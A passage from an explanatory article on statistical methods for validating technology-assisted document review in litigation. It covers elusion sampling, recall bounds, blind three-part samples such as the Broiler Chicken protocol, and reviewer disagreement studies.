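Suppose the company reads 3,000 documents to rule out 900 or more misses. If it has missed 900, the sample will be clean only 5% of the time, as intended. But if it has missed 450, the sample will still be clean only 22% of the time. To have a 50% chance of passing, the company can have missed only about 208. In Dimm's example, the test is meant to reject searches with recall below 70%, but a search needs recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail.

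With a larger sample, the lawyers are less likely to have to reopen a search that was good enough. The company could sample about 11,800 documents, almost four times as many as under accept on zero, and allow up to six relevant ones. A search that missed 900 relevant documents would still have only a 5% chance of passing, but one that missed 450 would pass 62% of the time. The result would also depend less on any one label. Dimm points out that under accept on zero, a reviewer can reverse the result by changing their mind about a single borderline document.

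### Sampling from a finite set

The formulas so far treat every draw as independent, as if each document went back into the set after someone read it. In practice nobody reads the same document twice, so each irrelevant document that comes out leaves slightly fewer places for a relevant one to hide. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution. If M of N unreviewed documents are relevant and people read n, the chance of a clean sample is

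C(N − M, n) / C(N, n).

The upper bound is the largest M for which this chance is still at least 5%. For a sample of 3,000 documents from 900,000, with no relevant documents found, the bound is 896. The simpler formula gives 898, which is accurate enough here.

The difference matters when the sample is a large part of the set. Suppose 3,000 documents are unreviewed and the lawyers read 1,500 of them, all irrelevant. Each missed document had about a one in two chance of being left out of the sample. If there were four missed documents, the sample would leave out all of them about 6% of the time. With five, that falls to about 3%, so the 95% upper bound on M is four. The simpler formula gives almost six. If the lawyers read all 3,000 and found them all irrelevant, M is zero, but the simpler formula still gives a bound of nearly three.

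Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example with 70,000 unreviewed items, a sample of 300 and a 2.5% risk of error. If the sample contains no relevant items, the exact upper bound on the number missed is 853. One relevant item in the sample raises the bound to 1,287, and two raise it to 1,668.

### Why labels on the selected documents are not enough

Estimating M from the 100,000 documents the lawyers have already labeled would take less work than reading thousands more, most of them irrelevant. Quant, the stopping rule that adds up the software's probabilities, tries to do this. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) describes another method, which estimates the rate of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones from the documents that people examined most recently.

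Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, who work at the London School of Economics, prove that no method of this kind can guarantee a useful bound. Take any method that uses the text of every document, the software's selection, and the lawyers' labels on the selected documents. It returns an upper bound on M, and its inventor promises that the bound will be correct at least 95% of the time, whichever documents are relevant. The proof is short:

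1. Imagine a twin company with the same documents, the same selection and the same labels on the selected documents. The only difference is that all 900,000 of its unread documents are relevant to its case.
2. The method gets exactly the same information from both companies, so it must treat them alike. If it uses random numbers, it has the same chance of returning any given bound for either company.
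3. For the twin, the only correct bound is 900,000. To keep its inventor's promise, the method must return 900,000 at least 95% of the time.
4. It must therefore do the same for the real company.

These labels guarantee only that the number of relevant documents the company missed is no larger than the total number it left unread. More labels on the selected documents, more text, or a better algorithm would not improve that guarantee.

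The twin is unrealistic, since no real search leaves 900,000 relevant documents and nothing else. But the bound has to hold for every possible pattern of relevance, including this one, so lawyers who are willing to assume something about the pattern can do better than the bound. For example, if they assume that the software's probabilities are accurate, they can use Quant to get an estimate.

But the same argument works with a more believable twin. Suppose the twin's only missed documents are 5,000 emails that refer to the dismissal by a code name, and the real company's emails with that code name are about something else. The labels on the selected documents are identical, so the lawyers can't tell from them which company they are dealing with. They can assume that no such group of relevant emails exists, but they can't check this without opening some unread documents. Quant was accurate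 on one set of data and far off on another, as one would expect of an estimate that depends on this kind of assumption.

### How much reading any audit needs

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define an audit as any procedure that has people label some documents and then reports a bound. They prove that a valid audit of the unreviewed set can't use far fewer labels than a simple random sample.

Suppose the company wants to rule out 900 or more misses among its 900,000 unread documents. A good audit should pass the search at most 5% of the time if there are 900 or more misses, and at least 95% of the time if there are none. The second requirement is needed because an audit that never passes a search would meet the first but be useless.

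Now imagine a very clever audit that reads only 500 unread documents:

1. Run it on a collection with no misses. All 500 documents are irrelevant, and the audit passes the search at least 95% of the time.
2. Choose 900 of the unread documents at random and make them relevant, without telling the auditors. Each unread document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them, so the chance that the audit reads any of them is at most 500 in 1,000, or 50%.
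3. If it reads none of them, it sees exactly what it saw before. It makes the same choices, stops at the same point and passes the search.
4. It therefore passes a search with 900 misses at least 45% of the time (95% minus 50%), when the limit is 5%.

To bring the 45% down to 5%, the audit has to read at least 900 documents. In general, if N documents are unread, the audit must rule out m or more misses, δ is the permitted chance of wrongly passing a bad search and β is the permitted chance of failing a perfect one, then

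average number of unread documents read ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N / m.

The average is for a collection with no misses, the most favourable case. The auditors may choose each document to label based on the labels so far, stop at any point, and label all the selected documents without counting those labels. The proof assumes that every label is correct and that the auditors fix the collection, the cutoff and the audit rules before they see any labels.

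The table compares this minimum with a simple random sample in which reviewers find no relevant documents. It assumes 900,000 unread documents, and both δ and β are 5% in the second column.

| Misses to rule out (m or more) | Minimum for any valid audit | Simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 90 | 300 |
| 900 | 900 | 2,991 |
| 90 | 9,000 | 29,465 |
| 9 | 90,000 | about 254,800 |
| 1 | 810,000 | 855,000 |

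For most rows, the simple sample is a little over three times the minimum. A better design might save some of the extra reading, but halving the number of misses the company can tolerate will always roughly double the minimum. An elusion sample is a good way to rule out large numbers of misses, but it is impractical for ruling out a single missing memo. As the last row shows, the company would have to read 95% of the unreviewed set to be 95% sure that it had not missed any documents.

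Lawyers would probably find more relevant documents by sampling just below the cutoff, where misses are most likely. But this doesn't let them review fewer documents for the same guarantee, because the misses might be somewhere else. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a bound for samples that cover some groups of documents more heavily than others. Suppose the lawyers sample 1,500 documents from the 100,000 nearest the cutoff and 1,500 from the other 800,000, and all are irrelevant. If they split the 5% risk evenly between the groups, the bound on misses is about 2,200. If they had drawn the 3,000 documents evenly from the whole set, it would have been 900.

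There is more disagreement about whether to sample only the unreviewed set or the whole collection. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prefer the unreviewed set because any missed documents must be there. This makes the required sample only slightly smaller when most of the collection is unread. The company would need about 3,330 documents from the whole collection to match 3,000 from the unreviewed set. Dimm prefers the whole collection because reviewers may judge borderline documents differently when nearly everything they read is irrelevant. For a company in this position, it seems reasonable to review an extra 330 documents to remove that problem.

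### Repairing the search and testing it again

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recommends that lawyers decide before the review who will read the sample and what result will lead them to correct the review. It also recommends checking what the missed documents are about, because a pattern among them is a warning even if the numbers look good. Several of its authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

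Suppose the lawyers add their six relevant documents to the training data and the software re-ranks the collection. It now selects all six, along with some others. The remaining 2,994 documents in the sample are all irrelevant, but they no longer give a valid estimate of what the company has missed, because the six documents removed from the sample were used to retrain the software. Putting the 2,994 into the zero-count formula would wrongly suggest that the company has missed at most about 900 documents.

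The old sample looks clean only because the lawyers used it to find and remove its relevant documents, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that no relevant documents remain unreviewed. In the worst case, each of the 1,800 missed documents has its own unusual wording, and the software has learned to recognise only the six it was shown, leaving the other 1,794 unread.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require lawyers to strictly separate designing a search from certifying it (stating a bound with a guarantee). Lawyers may use any labels to design the search, but they must fix the search before anyone looks at the labels used to certify it. Even learning that a search failed, without seeing which documents it missed, could influence the next design. After a failed audit, lawyers can still use the old labels as training data, but they need new ones for the next certificate.

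The company would then have to read another 3,000 documents. This would take 60 hours at 50 documents an hour, but review is often slower. Oard and Webber report an average of 20 documents an hour in the 2007 TREC tests, and 14.8 in a review of 1.6 million documents for relevance and privilege. At those speeds, the new sample would take 150 or about 200 hours.

The lawyers can prepare for this by drawing 6,000 documents at the start and setting half of them aside unread. Suppose the first half leads to a repair that adds 50,000 documents to the review. About 167 of the documents they set aside will be among those 50,000. The other 2,833 or so are still a random sample of the 850,000 documents that remain unread. If they are all irrelevant, the bound on misses is again about 900, so the repair has not made the sample less accurate.

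Repeating an audit gives an inadequate search another chance to pass by luck, even if each audit uses new labels. For the same reason, Lewis and colleagues warn that a confidence interval is biased if lawyers also used its sample to decide when to stop.

One solution is to divide the permitted risk among the audits in advance. If the lawyers plan for up to five audits and allow a 1% risk in each, the total risk stays within 5%. Each clean sample then has to contain about 4,600 documents instead of 3,000.

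Dimm's multi-stage test divides the allowed error among its stages more efficiently. It draws random documents from the whole collection until it has 25 relevant ones, then counts how many of those the search had found. In the version designed to separate good searches from bad ones at about 75% recall, the search passes if it found at least 24 and fails if it found 14 or fewer. If the count falls in between, sampling continues to 50 relevant documents, then if necessary to 100, 200 and 400, with narrower limits each time. Dimm set the limits so that a search with recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing across all stages. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the first stage requires reading about 2,500 documents, and completing the last brings the total to about 40,000. A search with 90% recall would need about 5,000 on average.

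Lawyers can also use an audit to choose among several cutoffs, as long as they list the cutoffs beforehand. For ten cutoffs, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the allowed 5% chance of error by ten. Bounding elusion at 1% then requires a sample of 528 documents per cutoff, none of them relevant, instead of 299.

The lawyers can avoid even this extra reading if they also fix the number of misses they will tolerate. Suppose they might read the top 100,000, 150,000 or 200,000 documents. They first audit the set that would remain unread after 200,000. If it passes, they audit the larger set left after 150,000, and then the one left after 100,000. They stop at the first failure and choose the last cutoff that passed. Each audit can use the full 5% because reading fewer documents never reduces the number of misses. If one cutoff leaves too many misses, all the smaller ones do too, so the lawyers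 can only choose a bad cutoff if the first bad one they reach passes its audit. The chance of that is at most 5%.

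## From missed documents to recall

Suppose an audit shows that the company has probably missed no more than 3,550 relevant documents. To judge the search, the engineer also needs to know how many relevant documents it found. If it found 100,000, it probably missed at most a few percent, but if it found only 1,000, it may have missed most of them.

A low elusion rate does not determine recall either. Another company could draw an elusion sample of 3,000 and get the same result as the engineer's former employer. Both would estimate that 0.2% of their 900,000 unread documents were relevant, or about 1,800 missed, with a 95% interval of roughly 660 to 3,900. But if the other company had found only 800 relevant documents, compared with the former employer's 8,000, its recall would be much lower.

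| | 8,000 found | 800 found |
|---|---|---|
| Recall if 1,800 are missing (best estimate) | 82% | 31% |
| Recall if 660 are missing | 92% | 55% |
| Recall if 3,900 are missing | 67% | 17% |

Even if none of the 3,000 documents the other company sampled were relevant, it could still have missed 896 relevant ones, and its recall would then be only 47%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a general rule for this. If missed documents make up at most a share u of the collection, and all relevant documents make up at least a share a, then recall is at least 1 − u/a. Even if an audit shows that misses are at most 0.5% of the collection, the rule guarantees a recall of just 50% when only 1% of the collection is relevant.

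### Dividing found by found plus missed

When lawyers have read everything the software selected, they can use a simple formula:

recall ≈ F / (F + M̂)

F is the number of relevant documents they found, and M̂ is their estimate of M, the number missed. They get M̂ from the elusion sample. For an interval on recall, they replace M̂ with each end of the interval for missed documents, as in the table. The lawyer Ralph Losey proposed reporting recall this way in 2015 and called it "ei-Recall", short for "elusion interval recall". The method requires reading no documents beyond the elusion sample.

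The normal approximation, which takes 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, works no better for recall than for missed documents. For the engineer's former employer, it gives a recall range of about 70% to 94%, and both limits are too high.

In his 2013 article *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, William Webber showed that intervals from the normal approximation often contain the true recall less frequently than they should, according to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari. He also examined better approximations, whose intervals are meant to contain the true recall 95% of the time on average over many possible situations, though the rate could be lower in a particular lawsuit. He left one-sided lower bounds, and methods that guarantee their stated confidence in every situation, to future work.

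The engineer would probably prefer a guaranteed one-sided bound, since she wants to know the smallest share of the relevant documents the company could have found. If it missed at most 3,550 documents, the one-sided figure, then recall is at least 69%. This is a valid 95% bound only if the count of 8,000 is correct and the lawyers didn't reject any relevant documents they read.

### Sampling the whole collection

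Lawyers can also estimate recall directly. They label random documents from the whole collection until they have enough relevant ones, then count how many of those the search found. If it found 24 out of 29, the estimate is 83%. Dimm's multi-stage test works on this principle.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many relevant documents the sample contains, so the lawyers need a larger sample when prevalence is low. About 1% of the company's documents are relevant, so 3,000 random documents would contain about 29 relevant ones. If the search found 24 of them, the 95% interval for recall would be 64% to 94%. To narrow it to about five percentage points either way, the lawyers would need about 230 relevant documents in the sample. They would have to read about 23,500 documents to find that many, which would take 470 hours at 50 documents an hour. If only 0.1% of the collection were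 relevant, they would have to read about 230,000.

The cost is also high for lawyers who only want to show that recall is above some minimum. If π is the prevalence, ε the share of relevant documents they can tolerate missing and δ the accepted risk of error, a formula from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari gives the approximate number of documents to read:

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (π × ε)

To show 95% recall with 95% confidence at a prevalence of 1%, the lawyers must read about 6,000 documents, and the search must have found every relevant one among them. At a prevalence of 0.1%, they must read about 60,000.

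An elusion sample saves some of this reading because the lawyers already know F. For the same margin of five points, the engineer's former employer would need an elusion sample of about 17,300 documents, instead of 23,500 from the whole collection. The company that found only 800 relevant documents would save much more. It would need about 35,000 documents instead of 126,000, because random sampling from the whole collection would rarely turn up one of those 800.

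The direct method works only if the relevant documents in the sample are drawn at random. The lawyers can't save time by using the 8,000 they already have, because the search found all of those and its recall would appear to be 100%. They may decide in advance to stop at 230 relevant documents, but they must not stop when the recall estimate happens to look good.

### When nobody has read the selected documents

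Sometimes F is unknown too. A company may have a language model label the whole collection and may hand over the documents the model selects without having people read them all. Someone then has to estimate both the number of relevant documents found and the number missed.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do this with what they call a two-pool bound. People label one random sample of the selected documents and another of the excluded ones. From the selected documents they calculate a lower bound L on the number of relevant documents found, and from the excluded ones an upper bound U on the number missed. Then

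recall ≥ L / (L + U).

In their example, a program reads 100,000 sentences and selects 30,000. People label 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant. The best estimate is therefore that 6,000 of the selected sentences are relevant, with a lower bound of 4,983. The 70,000 excluded sentences are the items from the earlier example, where a sample of 300 contained no relevant items and the upper bound on misses was 853. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85.3%. Each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%.

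This result takes only 800 labels because relevant sentences are fairly common, at about 6% of the collection. The result is also fragile, since one relevant sentence among the 300 excluded ones would lower the recall bound to 79%, and two would lower it to 75%.

If people had read all 30,000 selected sentences and found exactly 6,000 relevant, they could have used the whole 5% risk for the bound on misses. That bound would fall to about 695, and recall would be at least 90%. But they would have had to read another 29,500 sentences to raise the lower bound on recall by less than five percentage points. When the excluded sample contributes most of the uncertainty, auditors can improve the bound with less reading by giving that sample more than half of the permitted risk. They have to choose this split before they see any labels.

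### Relevant documents that a reviewer rejected

So far, we have assumed that the lawyers judge every document correctly. In practice they will reject some relevant documents and accept some irrelevant ones. An elusion sample can't reveal either kind of mistake, because it is drawn only from documents that nobody has read.

The engineer's former employer read 100,000 documents, marked 8,000 as relevant and rejected 92,000. Suppose that 2% of the rejected documents, or 1,840, are relevant. That is about as many relevant documents as there are in the whole unreviewed set, and counting them lowers recall from 82% to 69%. If 10% of the 8,000 accepted documents are also irrelevant, the company has found only 7,200 relevant documents, and recall is 66%.

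Both errors make recall look higher than it is, and ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an extreme hypothetical. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as not relevant, and leave four million unread. In the elusion sample, 2% of the documents are relevant, so the review seems to have missed about 80,000 and recall seems to be 76%. But a check of the reviewed documents shows that 10% of those marked relevant are irrelevant and 40% of those marked not relevant are relevant. The review has found only 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, so recall is 37%.

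An error rate of 40% among the rejected documents would be remarkably bad. Grossman and Cormack suggest that perhaps 10% of the documents reviewers reject are relevant. At that rate, recall in the same example would be 59%, still 17 points below the estimate from the elusion sample.

ACEDS also quotes a real comparison that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. In a federal regulatory matter with few relevant documents, contract reviewers used Relativity's active learning tool. An elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the tool reported 100% recall. A subject-matter expert then labelled a random sample of the whole collection without knowing what the workflow had done with each document. By this direct method, recall was 64%.

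Redgrave's lawyers attribute the gap to the reviewers and to the quality checks on their work. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, the company doesn't hand it over, and the software is trained on the mistake. The lawyers say the 100% figure is accurate for the discarded documents. That is slightly overstated, because some of the missing 36 points may come from documents that nobody read.

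### The Broiler Chicken sample

A court-ordered check that covers both kinds of miss comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a federal case in Illinois. Maura Grossman wrote the order of January 2018 as special master, an expert whom a judge appoints to handle part of a case. ACEDS gives the sample sizes as 500, 500 and 2,000. The procedure works like this:

1. Draw 500 random documents from those that reviewers marked as relevant, 500 from those they rejected and 2,000 from the unreviewed set.
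2. Mix the 3,000 documents together and give them to a knowledgeable reviewer, without saying which group each came from or how anyone labelled it before.
3. In each group, multiply the share that this reviewer marks as relevant by the size of the group.
4. Divide the estimated number of relevant documents among those accepted by the estimated total for all three groups.

Applied to the engineer's former employer, the result might look like this:

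| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 8,000 | 500 | 450 | 7,200 |
| Read and rejected | 92,000 | 500 | 10 | 1,840 |
| Unread | 900,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,800 |

Recall is 7,200 / 10,840, or 66%. The lawyers must scale up each group separately, because each sampled document represents 16 documents in the accepted group, 184 in the rejected group and 450 in the unread group. If they just added up the sample counts, they would overestimate recall as 450 / 464, or 97%.

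The 66% is a fairer estimate of recall than 82%, but it is also uncertain. If the lawyers split a 5% risk of error equally among the three groups and use the least favourable end of each group's confidence interval, they can say with 95% confidence only that recall is at least about 45%. They could raise this lower bound by sampling more documents from the unread and rejected groups. A larger sample of the accepted documents would make little difference.

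Grossman and Cormack later proposed sampling the same three groups, with 400 accepted documents, 400 rejected ones and 1,600 unreviewed ones. If about 70% of the accepted documents are relevant, a sample of 400 estimates that share within about five percentage points. If 10% of the rejected documents are relevant, the margin is about three points. The unreviewed set needs a larger sample because relevant documents are rare there. If all 1,600 sampled documents are irrelevant, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.23% of the set is relevant. The total of 2,400 is the conventional sample size in e-discovery. Grossman and Cormack consider it proportionate for most matters but reject the usual statistical reason for it.

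They regard recall of around 70% to 80% as a sign of an adequate review, but only if it comes from a blind sample like this one and the missed documents include nothing new or important. A company that reports 75% from an elusion sample has not met the same standard, because its estimate doesn't account for its reviewers' mistakes.

Blinding matters because a reviewer who knows that a document comes from the discard pile expects it to be irrelevant. But a blind reviewer can still make mistakes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a partial correction for the unread documents. If the reviewer recognises at least 75% of the relevant documents, dividing the bound on misses by 0.75 keeps it valid. For the engineer's former employer, this raises the bound on misses from 3,550 to about 4,730 and lowers the recall bound from 69% to 63%. The correction doesn't work for the found documents, because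 accepting irrelevant ones by mistake would make L too high.

The main ways to estimate recall compare as follows. The first two reading figures are for the company that found 8,000 documents.

| Method | Formula | Documents to read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole collection | Relevant sampled documents that the search found / all relevant sampled documents | About 23,500 for a margin of five points | Very costly when prevalence is low |
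| Elusion sample, including ei-Recall | F / (F + M̂) | About 17,300 for a margin of five points | Recall looks too high if reviewers made mistakes |
| Two-pool bound | L / (L + U) | 800 in the published example | Low by design, but invalid if labels in the samples are wrong |
| Blind three-part sample | Relevant accepted / (relevant accepted + relevant rejected + relevant unread) | 3,000 in *Broiler Chicken* | Wide interval, because it estimates three quantities |

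Courts have since imposed the *Broiler Chicken* method on reluctant parties. According to an ACEDS article, judges in litigation against Uber and in the *Insulin Pricing* case rejected proposals to use only an elusion sample and ordered the three-part sample instead. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.

### Comparing the two checks on one lawsuit

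*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues including Grossman and Cormack, provides the most detailed comparison of a blind sample with elusion alone. The study used documents from an Irish lawsuit over the failure of a large insurance company, with claims of about $1 billion. Ten barristers, paid at commercial rates, searched 169,000 documents for ten broad categories of material.

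For each category, a pair of barristers searched once with Grossman and Cormack's CAL tool and once with a leading commercial tool, which ACEDS identifies as Relativity's. There was a gap between the two searches so that they would remember less of the first. They stopped each search after three consecutive batches of 200 documents in which fewer than 5% were relevant.

An independent reviewer then labelled a blind sample, which included up to 400 documents for each combination of decisions under the two tools, plus 1,600 that neither tool had brought up. For the commercial tool, the researchers also ran an elusion test. The barristers who had done the search read the elusion sample, and then an independent reviewer read it. The lawsuit settled before the work was complete, so the blind results cover only six categories. The table gives the estimated recall of the commercial tool.

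| Category | Blind sample | Elusion sample, original reader | Elusion sample, independent reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

With the original readers, the elusion test gave recall estimates 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind sample in five categories and 14 points lower in category 4. O'Halloran and colleagues call for lawyers to stop using the elusion test immediately, and they discuss the five high results at length but not the low one.

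In category 9, the recall estimate depended heavily on who read the elusion sample. The barristers had found about 1,080 relevant documents and left about 164,000 unread. If the sample had the usual 2,395 documents, the original reader marked only one or two as relevant, while the independent reader marked about two dozen. This difference lowered estimated recall from 91% to 40%. An independent reader alone doesn't solve the problem, however, since in category 7 the second reading moved the estimate further from the blind result.

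The study is good evidence that recall estimated from an elusion sample alone can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence of how wrong such estimates usually are. It covers six categories in one lawsuit and reports no confidence intervals. The published formula uses relevant documents "in the sample", with no explanation of how the researchers scaled each group to its full size, so readers can't check the blind estimates from the paper alone. Grossman and Cormack also built the CAL tool, which had higher blind recall than its competitor in all six categories.

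### Keyword filters before TAR

Many companies run a keyword search first and use TAR only on the documents that match. Suppose their files contain 10,000 relevant documents. The keywords keep 80% of them, or 8,000, and TAR finds 85% of those, or 6,800. Total recall is

0.80 × 0.85 = 68%.

A company that reports 85% recall is describing only the TAR review, not the keyword filter that came before it. An elusion sample drawn after the filter can't correct this, because the 2,000 relevant documents that the keywords removed are no longer in the set. For total recall to reach 75%, TAR would have to find 94% of the remaining relevant documents.

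Reviewers' mistakes reduce recall further. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if keywords, TAR and reviewers each have a recall of 85%, total recall is the product of the three, 61%. Without the keyword filter it would be 72%. If each has a recall of 70%, the total is 34%. Multiplying is exact as long as the recall of each step is measured on the relevant documents that survived the previous one. A TAR tool's recall on unfiltered files might not apply after a keyword filter, since keywords tend to keep the documents that are easiest to recognise.

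Courts have sometimes overlooked this loss. In 2013, the court in the *Biomet* hip implant litigation concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". Grossman and Cormack point out that, by the estimate before the court, the keyword search had kept only about 60% of the relevant documents. Even perfect software and reviewers could not have raised total recall above that.

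They advise against filtering with keywords before TAR unless cost or technical limits make it necessary. In that case, the company can use very broad keywords, which keep more of the relevant documents but also many irrelevant ones. Having people read every match would be too expensive, but TAR can rank far more documents than people can read.

They also recommend adding a random sample of 1,600 documents that the keywords removed, which brings the validation sample to 4,000. This can reveal a very bad filter but can't confirm that a filter is very good. If the keywords removed a million documents and all 1,600 in the sample are irrelevant, up to 2,300 relevant ones could still be among the million. If 8,000 relevant documents remained after the filter, the company could show only that the keywords had kept at least 78% of the relevant documents.

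## Reviewer disagreement and tests of TAR against human review

Even with a blind sample, a person has to decide which documents are relevant, and two competent lawyers often label the same document differently. Every recall figure therefore depends on whose labels the evaluator takes as correct. A search with 80% recall by one lawyer's labels may have 50% by another's. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari instead treat relevance as a fixed property of each document, which an auditor discovers by labelling it.

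### How often reviewers agree

Suppose two of the company's lawyers separately read the same 1,000 documents. One marks 60 as relevant and the other marks 50, and 40 documents are on both lists. They agree about 970 of the 1,000, which sounds reassuring, but nearly all of that agreement concerns documents that are obviously irrelevant. Researchers therefore use overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which leaves those documents out:

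overlap = documents both reviewers call relevant / documents at least one of them calls relevant

Here it is 40 / 70, or 57%.

Overlap limits how well anyone can score. If the second lawyer's labels are the standard, the first lawyer has found 40 of 50 relevant documents, a recall of 80%. Her precision is 40 / 60, or 67%. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which depends only on the overlap J:

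F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

That gives 73%. Software that copied the first lawyer's decisions perfectly would also score 73% against the second lawyer's.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) collects measurements from real reviewers. The best known come from Ellen Voorhees (2000), who compared three professional assessors on 13,435 documents and 49 search topics. Overlap between pairs of assessors was 42% to 49%. Voorhees concluded that a search system could reach about 65% recall at 65% precision in practice, because that was how well people agreed.

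Many lawyers doubted that this applied to them. They assumed that a document request defines relevance more precisely than an ordinary search topic does, and that lawyers are better judges of it. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) tested this using documents that the US Justice Department had demanded when Verizon and MCI merged. More than 200 lawyers had reviewed about two million of them. Two new teams of professional reviewers read a random sample of 5,000, of which the original lawyers had marked 490 as relevant. The published rates imply that Team A marked about 1,200 and Team B about 1,400. Each team's overlap with the original review was only 16%, and their overlap with each other was 28%.

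Reviewers also disagree with their own earlier decisions. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, cite their 2017 study of a state archivist who judged the same records twice. The overlap between his two sets of decisions ranged from 60% to 81%, depending on the category.

| Whose labels | Overlap | F1 of one set measured against the other |
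|---|---|---|
| Voorhees's assessors (three pairs) | 42–49% | about 59–66% |
| Verizon: original review and Team A | 16% | 28% |
| Verizon: original review and Team B | 16% | 27% |
| Verizon: Team A and Team B | 28% | 44% |
| Archivist, records under legal hold | 81% | 89% |
| Archivist, public records | 60% | 75% |
| Archivist, restricted records | 64% | 78% |

The last column applies the formula above. It is only approximate for Voorhees, whose overlaps are averages over many topics.

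The archivist's results are the most useful for judging recall claims because he knew the material and nobody else's interpretation was involved. Even so, a program that exactly reproduced his first set of decisions about public records would have an F1 of 75% against his second set. If a vendor reports 95% recall and 95% precision on a question that calls for judgment, a reader has reason to ask how independent the person who set the standard was.

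### One review, two recall figures

The Verizon sample shows how much the choice of standard matters. Teams A and B disagreed about 1,487 documents. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the three researchers, decided each one without knowing how the original lawyers had labelled it. Where the teams agreed, their label stood. The study therefore had two possible standards, the adjudicated labels and the original review.

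| Team | Recall / precision by the adjudicated labels | Recall / precision by the original review |
|---|---|---|
| A (people) | 77% / 61% | 49% / 20% |
| B (people) | 84% / 56% | 53% / 18% |
| C (software-assisted) | – | 46% / 27% |
| D (software-assisted) | – | 53% / 30% |

Team A labelled the documents once, but its recall is 77% against the adjudicated standard and 49% against the original review. The adjudicated standard contains roughly 950 relevant documents and the original review 490, and the two lists differ a lot. The adjudicated figures also overstate both teams' recall, because the litigator never saw any relevant document that both teams missed, so it doesn't count as missed.

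Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the software was at least as accurate as a second review by people. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, accept that using software was reasonable but reject the comparison. The original labels came from over 200 lawyers who were presumably as inconsistent as the teams in the study, so where a new label differed from an original one, either could be wrong. The adjudicated labels would have been a better standard, but one of the software providers had used them in its own work. Team B's recall was also slightly higher than either software provider's.

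Grossman and Cormack, who took the other side of this debate, also call the result inconclusive. Changing the standard moves the human teams' precision by about 40 percentage points, while the software's advantage in precision is about 10 points.

### The 2011 study

In 2011, lawyers mostly defended automated review as a cheaper but less reliable substitute for reading every document. Grossman and Cormack set out that year to show that it could be better than human review. They used data from the 2009 TREC tests, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. The organisers invented a lawsuit and seven document requests for the tests.

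Grossman and Cormack analysed five searches by two of the participating teams. H5, a San Francisco search firm, handled one request with many very precise queries. Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo handled four, using a search engine and then active learning.

| Subject of the request | Team | Documents read | Documents handed over | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Waterloo | 6,145 | 2,154 | 78% | 91% |
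| Deals said to meet an accounting rule | Waterloo | 12,646 | 8,746 | 67% | 88% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 4,369 | 2,719 | 87% | 69% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | H5 | 20,000 | 2,994 | 76% | 84% |
| Fantasy football and betting | Waterloo | 34,446 | 23,252 | 76% | 91% |

Average recall was 76.7% and average precision was 84.7%. Nobody read more than about 4% of the collection for any request. The Waterloo team spent a total of about 118 hours on its four requests, taking about three seconds per document during active learning.

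For each request, TREC had reviewers label a sample of about 7,000 of the 836,165 documents. For their comparison, Grossman and Cormack used these labels to estimate how the same reviewers would have done on the whole collection. Volunteer law students labelled the samples for two of the five requests, and lawyers at professional review companies labelled the other three.

The same standard applied to the software-assisted searches and the manual review. A reviewer's label counted as correct unless one of the search teams appealed, in which case a senior lawyer, the "topic authority", made the final decision. Grossman and Cormack concluded that the software-assisted searches had beaten manual review on recall, precision and F1. On her website, Grossman describes the study as evidence that exhaustive manual review "is not a gold standard".

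Keeling and colleagues argue that lawyers have read far too much into the study. In their view, it tested whether software could ever beat human review in one rather unrealistic setting. They add that almost nobody reads an entire collection, because lawyers normally narrow it with keywords or software first. In 2020, they knew of no study that compared software alone with that kind of review.

They also say that the design favoured the software. The topic authority's double role clearly did, because the search teams could ask this lawyer what counted as relevant, and the same lawyer later ruled on their appeals. The reviewers worked from the topic authority's written guidelines. If measured recall partly reflects agreement with whoever sets the standard, being able to question that person is a big advantage. This access probably helps explain how the teams beat Voorhees's limit of 65% recall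 at 65% precision, which applies to people who judge independently.

The appeals are harder to call biased. A reviewer's label counted as correct by default, so without appeals the reviewers would have had perfect scores. If a search team and a reviewer made the same mistake, nobody appealed and the mistake lowered neither side's score.

A more important limitation is that people had read every document the Waterloo team submitted. The study therefore compared a few specialists, who used software and read a small part of the collection, with students and contract lawyers who would have read all of it. It doesn't show how precise the software would have been by itself. Cormack also worked on one of the two winning efforts, and he and Grossman both helped coordinate that part of TREC, so neither was a neutral observer.

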